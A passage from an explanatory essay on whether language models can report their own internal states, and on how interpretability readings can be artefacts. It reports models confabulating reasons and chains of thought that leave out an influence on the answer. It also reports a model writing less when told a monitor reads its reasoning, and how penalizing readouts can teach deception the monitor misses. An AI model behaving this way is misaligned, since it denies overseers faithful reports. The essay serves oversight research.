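In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered as the assistant it had been trained to be, and they conclude that the later stages of training largely bring out the ability. Similarly, Lindsey found that models without that training often reported thoughts nobody had injected, and did no better overall than if they had detected nothing.

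### What the model may be detecting

The injected pattern might just make the model more likely to answer yes. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. The pattern might also make the model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is one way to do that. In a second version of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming to detect it. It still detected 18% of the injections.

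The model might also mistake the pattern for a word in its prompt. To test this, Lindsey injected a pattern while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models did both tasks well above chance, so the pattern had not simply replaced the text.

Correctly naming the concept is limited evidence of self-observation, because a pattern for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely. Once a model has started a sentence about its injected thought, the pattern may supply the word by itself. This doesn't explain why the model reported a thought at all. The model might have a general way of detecting unusual activations, whatever they represent. Random patterns, which don't represent anything, also led Opus 4.1 to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, though only at a much greater strength. It described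 these patterns as being about things like mirrors or water.

Experiments on large open models support this explanation. These models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". For example, a model injected with the pattern for penicillin might correctly report something unusual but identify it as "apple".

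The prompt's explanation also helped. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. Even a model that can detect a pattern injected from outside may be unable to report the ordinary processing behind a recommendation.

### Reasons for a word it never chose

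Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the question of why a model did something. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Opus 4.1 normally said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test with the pattern for "bread" added to the model's activations before the planted word. The model now tended to accept the word as its own and made up a reason for thinking of bread. In one case it retracted its explanation as too strange.

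The text was the same in both versions, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its stored activations. Adding the pattern after the planted word, while the model read the question, did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to check what it had been about to say, which is a real form of self-reading, even though Lindsey had falsified the activations it relied on. The model made up the explanation it gave with its answer.

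People can also be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

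Michael Gazzaniga found a similar effect in patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In one case, the left half, which controls speech, saw a chicken's claw, while the right half saw a snowy scene. The patient's left hand, which the right half controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. When asked why, the patient said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

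Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some theorists consider human introspection an elaborate illusion. Dehaene and Naccache think genuine introspection exists, but mostly for slow, step-by-step thinking. They suspect that language models have a similar limit, and point to earlier work by Anthropic on addition. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. In fact, one part of the network had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit.

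In the experiments with photographs and split-brain patients, the experimenters knew the real cause because they had arranged it. In the addition study, researchers could find the cause by tracing the activations. Nobody can trace the cause of a person's choice in comparable detail.

### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is a self-report, but it is also part of the computation, because the model can use what it has written when it produces later tokens. If a calculation has too many steps for one forward pass, the model has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the chain of thought is the obvious place. This makes the text more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards, at least for tasks the model can't do without it.

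Models can do a growing number of tasks without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long it takes a person to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time without written reasoning. This time horizon was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and doubled roughly every 373 days across models, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. At the median rate, it would reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

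That trend may already be too slow. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the time horizon may have grown about tenfold. If that increase applies to Redwood's 3 minutes, Astra has already passed the level the trend predicts for 2030.

OpenAI also found that a reader can learn less from Astra's written reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In these tests, a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and answers a question about what the first model did. For example, the researchers add a hint to a problem, check whether the hint changes the first model's answers, and ask the monitor the same question. The score depends on both how many real cases the monitor catches and how many false ones it rules out, so a monitor can't score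 well by flagging everything.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when the reasoning was longer, but it remained on two sets of tests. In one, a patient's opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. This resembles the planted word and the swapped photographs, where something the explanation left out had determined the choice. But Astra's final answers in the same test mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so the reasoning doesn't always reveal more than the answer.

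These results come from tests in which nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. The simpler problem is that a model may leave out steps it doesn't need to write down.

### When a question changes the answer

Applying a lens or a probe to copied activations has no effect on the model, but a question stays in the context and can influence everything the model writes next. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant will take an allergy into account when it recommends a drug. If the tester first asks what the user is allergic to, the answer puts "penicillin" right before the request, which makes a safe recommendation more likely. If the assistant then recommends a safe drug, the tester can't tell whether it would have done so without the reminder.

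A tester can fork a network's run, ask about the allergy in one branch, and request the recommendation in the other. The second branch shows what the assistant does when nobody has reminded it of the allergy. Psychologists can't fork a person, but they can ask one group a question and leave another group alone. That comparison shows the question's average effect, but not what a particular person would have done without it.

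Even in a forked branch, the answer depends on the wording of the question. Lindsey had models copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and found the pattern for that word in their activations. When the models were told not to think about aquariums, the pattern was weaker but still stronger than those for words the prompt hadn't mentioned. Similarly, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the word "damn" appeared in the J-space when a model failed to suppress a thought. Asking a model whether it is thinking about aquariums could therefore produce the pattern in question.

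Knowing that it will be read can also change what a system writes. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write disproportionately less.

### Training on an interruption

Training a model on its answers has a more lasting effect than asking the question, because it affects every later conversation.

Gurnee and colleagues used this deliberately in a method called counterfactual reflection training. If Claude uses its J-space both to reason silently and to put things into words, changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it thinks in that situation, even when it says nothing. They therefore trained a model to set out ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but did not train it on how to behave in the task itself.

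The model's behaviour improved in the original tasks, where nobody interrupted it. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space during those tasks, and when the researchers removed them from the activations, most of the improvement disappeared. This shows that the improvement depended largely on these representations, rather than on some other effect of training on ethical text.

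The same approach might make an assistant safer when it recommends drugs. Its developers could train it to say, if interrupted before a recommendation, that it should check for allergies. It might then check more often when nobody interrupts, though whether this would work for such a specific habit is an open question. Training a model to describe its thinking may also change that thinking, so developers can't assume that the new descriptions apply to the model as it was before that training.

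### Rewarding clean readouts

Developers could also use a readout as a training signal, by penalizing a model whenever its written reasoning, or a description of its activations, shows signs of deception. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming less deceptive or by continuing to deceive in a form the readout misses. The reward is the same in both cases, so a readout that shows no deception after such training is much weaker evidence of honesty than the same readout from a model never trained this way.

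For this reason, developers try to keep at least some readouts out of training. Anthropic (2025) states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it still does not train on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on its written reasoning. Astra's reasoning became less informative anyway, and OpenAI is still investigating why. One clue is that during training, Astra got better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning as it got better at doing tasks without written reasoning. Avoiding direct training pressure on the reasoning may be necessary to keep it useful as a readout, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

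## Telling a true reading from an artefact

A tool can find patterns in pure noise, or real patterns that don't mean what they seem to. Neuroscientists faced both problems before interpretability researchers did. Their best-known example of the first is an fMRI scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show brain activity.

### A salmon in the scanner

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Software compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, and marked the voxel as active if noise alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 tests. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.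 Bennett recalls, in a blog post quoted by Stanford Law School, being astonished that three of the voxels sat together on the midline of the salmon's brain.

One in 1,000 sounds strict, but the limit applies to each voxel separately. With 10,000 voxels, noise alone gives:

expected false positives = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

The second line assumes that the voxels are independent. In the salmon, about 8 false positives were expected, and the analysis found twice as many. The excess isn't evidence of brain activity. The software had blurred the images, as is usual, so noise in one voxel leaked into its neighbours and false positives tended to come in clumps. Many researchers ignored small clusters as a precaution, but blurring makes this less effective than it seems. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic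 Salmon*, the journal version of the study by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, cites a simulation in which random noise produced "active" clusters almost every time, even with a limit of 0.005 and a minimum cluster of ten voxels.

Statisticians commonly use two corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive in the whole scan. The simplest version divides that limit by the number of tests, so a limit of 0.05 for a scan of 10,000 voxels becomes 0.000005 for each voxel. The other correction limits the share of false positives among the voxels found, usually to 5%. In the salmon, that share was about 50%, because about 8 of the 16 voxels would have passed by chance. Either correction removed all 16 voxels, even with the limit relaxed to 25%.

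Every major fMRI program already included corrections for multiple comparisons. Yet Bennett and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 relevant studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one, as had only 9 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session. The team suspected that researchers skipped the corrections because they did not want to lose their results.

These corrections don't prevent the error of selecting voxels and measuring them on the same data. If a researcher picks the voxels that correlate most strongly with some behaviour and then reports the strength of that correlation, the figure will be too high, because the selection favours voxels where noise raised the correlation. An AI researcher who tries a probe on 80 layers and reports the best score makes the same mistake, unless the score comes from fresh examples. According to Scientific American's *Lessons from a dead fish*,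 an analysis at the US National Institute of Mental Health found unintentional biases in almost half of the neuroimaging studies in well-known journals.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Their simplest example is BERT, an older language model, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found some, but only because they had deliberately left out the statistical correction for running many tests.

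The harder cases involve effects too large to be chance. Linear probes trained to detect positive reviews from the real BERT's activations did far better than guessing at every layer. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of the same kind of probe trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although the real model was starting to do better in the later layers.

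A probe can read a reviewer's opinion from an untrained network because the network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, and much of that pattern survives a pass through random layers. The probe can then learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about opinions. An allergy probe could likewise succeed by detecting the word "allergic" in a network that has learned nothing about allergies.

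Another test used place names. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations, which looked like evidence of an internal map of the world. Méloux and colleagues repeated this with Pythia-160M, a small open model. Using only the table that turns input tokens into numbers, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in location. When they kept this table but randomised the layers, a probe at the last layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times what chance variation would produce. So the layers do add some information about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

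Methods based on interventions can also produce artefacts. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which researchers found circuits in random networks, and others in which random networks appeared to carry out an algorithm the researchers had proposed.

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many networks that lack the mechanism, and count how often the result is at least as good. If b out of B such networks match or beat the real one, then:

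p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. With 100 networks, p can be as low as 0.0099. None of this requires retraining the model under study, so researchers can also do it with large models. Méloux and colleagues also want every study to state which questions its explanation should answer, what other explanations it considered and how uncertain the result is. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

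### What each control rules out

The right comparison depends on the claim. Suppose a probe detects allergies with 90% accuracy. A researcher can shuffle the labels, so that "allergic" and "not allergic" no longer match the conversations, and train the probe again. If it still scores 90%, the test is flawed, perhaps because the same conversations appear in both training and testing. If accuracy falls to chance, that only shows that the activations contain some trace of the allergy. The random copies of BERT would have passed this control, because they carried information about the reviews.

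Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows what training has added. If the two score equally on a probe, the information may still be present in the trained network. When Méloux and colleagues probed BERT for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers scored higher than the untrained copies. The other layers also held plenty of information about parts of speech, but much of it came directly from the input words.

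Shuffling the weights destroys the network's computation but keeps the trained numbers, so the overall sizes of the weights are unchanged. A reading that stays the same after shuffling must rest on those sizes or on a lucky guess, as when Claude still named CIFAR-10 after Ahmed had shuffled a classifier's weights. Ahmed's reordering of the labels was a more precise control, because it changed only the convention Claude was relying on.

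Méloux and colleagues suggest testing claims about individual neurons by randomly rotating the activations. A linear probe can still find everything it found before, because all the activation vectors rotate together, but each number is now a mixture of many neurons. If the rotated numbers look as meaningful as the original neurons did, the labels carry little information about those neurons. To check for confabulation, a researcher could also give a verbalizer activations from an untrained network, which contain nothing to describe, and see what it writes.

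### Several explanations for the same data

A reading can pass all these controls and still be only one of several that fit the data. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the available data can single out one answer. Méloux and colleagues argue that most common questions in interpretability are not identifiable. They use a tiny circuit to show why, but the penicillin example illustrates the point just as well.

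Suppose an assistant keeps two records of whether the user is allergic, A and B. Each is 1 if the user is allergic and 0 if not. The assistant gives a warning if at least one of them is 1:

warning = A or B

A common way to test an explanation is to keep only the parts it includes, set everything else to zero, and check that the behaviour stays the same. The assistant still warns exactly the right users when a researcher keeps only A, only B, or both, so three explanations get a perfect score. Choosing the simplest explanation eliminates "A and B together", which is the correct answer, and leaves a tie between the other two.

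In a different experiment, the researcher takes a user with no allergy and sets A to 1. The assistant gives a warning, which it would not do if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 instead also produces a warning, which rules out the explanation that only A matters.

Choosing the right experiment was easy here because we knew about both records. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which parts back each other up, and the backup may depend on the input. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay introducing a survey of eight neuroscientists, mentions a theoretical result that the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows, in the worst case, exponentially with the number of neurons. With only thirty neurons, there are already about a billion subsets to switch off.

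Méloux and colleagues argue that even if a network runs one particular algorithm and the task is to find it, as some researchers hold, the evidence still has to distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives. When it can't, they recommend reporting all the explanations that fit. For the assistant above, that would mean saying "either record is enough" instead of claiming to have found the allergy circuit.

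### Removing, restoring and swapping

Interventions give better evidence than correlations, but removing a part and restoring it can lead to opposite conclusions about the same circuit. Compare the assistant above with another that has one record of the allergy and one of the drug under discussion. This second assistant warns only if the user is allergic and the drug is penicillin. Both users are allergic and ask about penicillin.

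| Experiment | Two records of the allergy, either is enough | Allergy and drug, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one record | the warning stays | the warning disappears |
| Remove both, then restore one | the warning returns | no warning |

In the first assistant, removal suggests that neither record matters, while restoring suggests that either is enough on its own. In the second, removal makes each record look essential, while restoring makes each look useless. A researcher who does only one of the experiments will therefore misjudge one of the assistants.

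Removing a part shows whether the system can manage without it. If nothing changes, another part may have taken over, which happens often enough in language models that researchers have named it the hydra effect. If the behaviour breaks, the removal may have damaged the system in general. Removing something else of the same size tests for this. In one replication of the J-space study, this control did almost as much harm as the targeted removal.

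*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes how an injury to one place in a brain can also disturb distant areas, even ones with no direct connection to it. Neuroscientists call this diaschisis. Because of this effect, even removing every part in turn doesn't isolate what each part does.

Restoring a part, as in causal tracing, shows that the part can carry enough information to bring back the answer. Méloux and colleagues accept that the size of this effect is well defined. The effect doesn't establish that the mechanism is located in that part, which researchers wrongly inferred when they took tracing as a guide to where a model stores its facts.

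**Swapping** replaces a part's contents with contents from another run. It is the most specific of the three, because general damage is unlikely to turn Spanish into French, as the J-space swaps did. But the result can depend on the direction of the swap. If A and B both record whether a user is allergic, writing "allergic" into A for a user without the allergy triggers a warning, but writing "not allergic" into A for an allergic user does nothing, because B still records the allergy. Someone who tried only the second swap would conclude that A was irrelevant.

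A successful swap can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues cite cases in which changing part of an activation switched on a route the network wasn't otherwise using. Such an experiment shows how to control the model, but not how the model normally reaches its answer. A failed swap may still be informative about the probe. In the counting study, the models kept their answers when researchers changed what the probe would read.

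These experiments can all start from the same intact copy of an artificial network, which isn't possible with a brain. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a study in which researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. The neurons had been active when the fish swam, but destroying them had very mixed effects. The fish swam more often after researchers destroyed neurons in one area they had thought important for swimming and posture.

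Nobody could put those cells back and check the result in the same fish. A damaged brain may also reorganise, so a later test may measure a different system. In people, researchers mostly have to rely on damage from strokes and accidents. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* compares this to studying a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. An investigator could pick out the ones with no picture, look for the damage they share, and discover that the video card is necessary, but still have no idea how it works.

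### A chip with nothing hidden

Another way to test a method is to try it on a system people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulator built from these connections was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor and wire in the simulator, about 1.5 GB of data per second, while it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

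The analyses should have produced a description of the chip that any computer science student could give. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. It then saves the result and fetches the next instruction. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

| Method | What it found | The catch |
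|---|---|---|
| Group the transistors by their connections | several "types" | the chip has only one physical type |
| Remove each transistor in turn | 1,565 that no game needed and 1,560 that every game needed | no indication of what any of them does |
| Compare activity with the picture on the screen | a few that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | none of the five examples shown directly controls brightness |
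| Average the activity in each region | rhythms much like those in brain recordings | the rhythms are by-products |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | some real links, such as from the decoder to the status bits | it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | the chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | no indication of how it processes instructions |

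Disabling any one of the remaining 385 transistors stopped some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that some games needed during start-up and others didn't, so it would be a mistake to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor.

Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring map, perfect recordings and unlimited experiments, and still did not find the fetch-and-decode cycle, so lack of data was clearly not the problem. Their methods compared single transistors, or averages over many, with a whole game, but the explanation is at the levels in between. Starting a game also uses many functions at once, and Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have taught them more if they had been able to make the chip repeat one operation. The map did allow a working simulation, but someone can run a copy of the chip without knowing how it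 works.

When Jonas first presented the study, the audience was split. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. A chip runs separate programs, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Brains also rewire themselves as they learn and have backups for many functions. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, largely agrees with Jonas and Kording that it isn't clear whether current methods could ever reveal how the brain computes.

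Sejnowski's point about software is a good one. The three games are different programs running on the same chip, so there was no reason to expect each game to have its own transistor. A language model is more like the chip in this respect, since the same weights handle every prompt. Sejnowski's other points are less damaging, because they mostly describe ways a brain is harder to study. As Jonas and Kording note, the chip has fewer parts, only one kind of part and no randomness, and the methods still failed on it.

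Benster objects, more practically, that the study left out stimulation. An experimenter could apply chosen voltages to a single transistor and learn what it does, then move up to gates, and then to an adder. This might well work on the chip, although nobody knows what a brain's equivalent of an adder is, or whether it has one. The study is therefore good evidence against the methods it tried, but it doesn't show that nobody could understand the chip from the outside.

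A known answer can also make a method look better than it is. Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warns that researchers who know what they should find may steer the analysis toward it without noticing. Tests with planted answers also favour methods that find simple things, because people plant things that are simple enough to describe.

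Lindsay would rather test the methods on trained networks that nobody understands yet. A method would have to suggest how the network works, and the researcher would use that idea to predict the result of a new experiment. The OpenAI team did this when they used their understanding of a bracket-counting circuit to predict that long lists would cause mistakes. Work on artificial networks has already undermined an old assumption in neuroscience that a neuron matters for a task because it responds strongly to one kind of thing. Lindsay cites studies in which networks with more selective neurons sometimes performed worse.

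### Whether prediction is enough

A decoder can be very accurate without showing how anything works, and scientists disagree about how much that matters. Jack Gallant, whose laboratory is famous for decoding images from fMRI, once told a group of students that he cared only about predicting, not explaining. Gessell, in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, recalls being shocked by this.

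*Trading places*, by contrast, treats a causal explanation as a prediction that continues to hold when someone intervenes. For example, the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA can cause headaches, so an algorithm could use patients' headaches to predict who is benefiting from it. But if doctors treated the headaches, the prediction would fail while the benefit continued, because the drug works by raising dopamine. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* makes a similar point with Ptolemy's model, which predicted the positions of the planets well for a thousand years even though it wrongly put the Earth at the center.

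Crook and Kästner argue in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that neuroscientists can use deep networks to predict brain activity without giving up on understanding the brain, even though the networks themselves are hard to understand.

How much explanation a reading needs depends on its use. A man who speaks through an implant needs the right words to come out, and he can tell when they don't. Someone checking a medical assistant for safety may not be able to tell when a reading is wrong. A probe that detects allergies from the word "rash" will do well in every test where allergic users mention a rash, but miss those who write about swelling instead.
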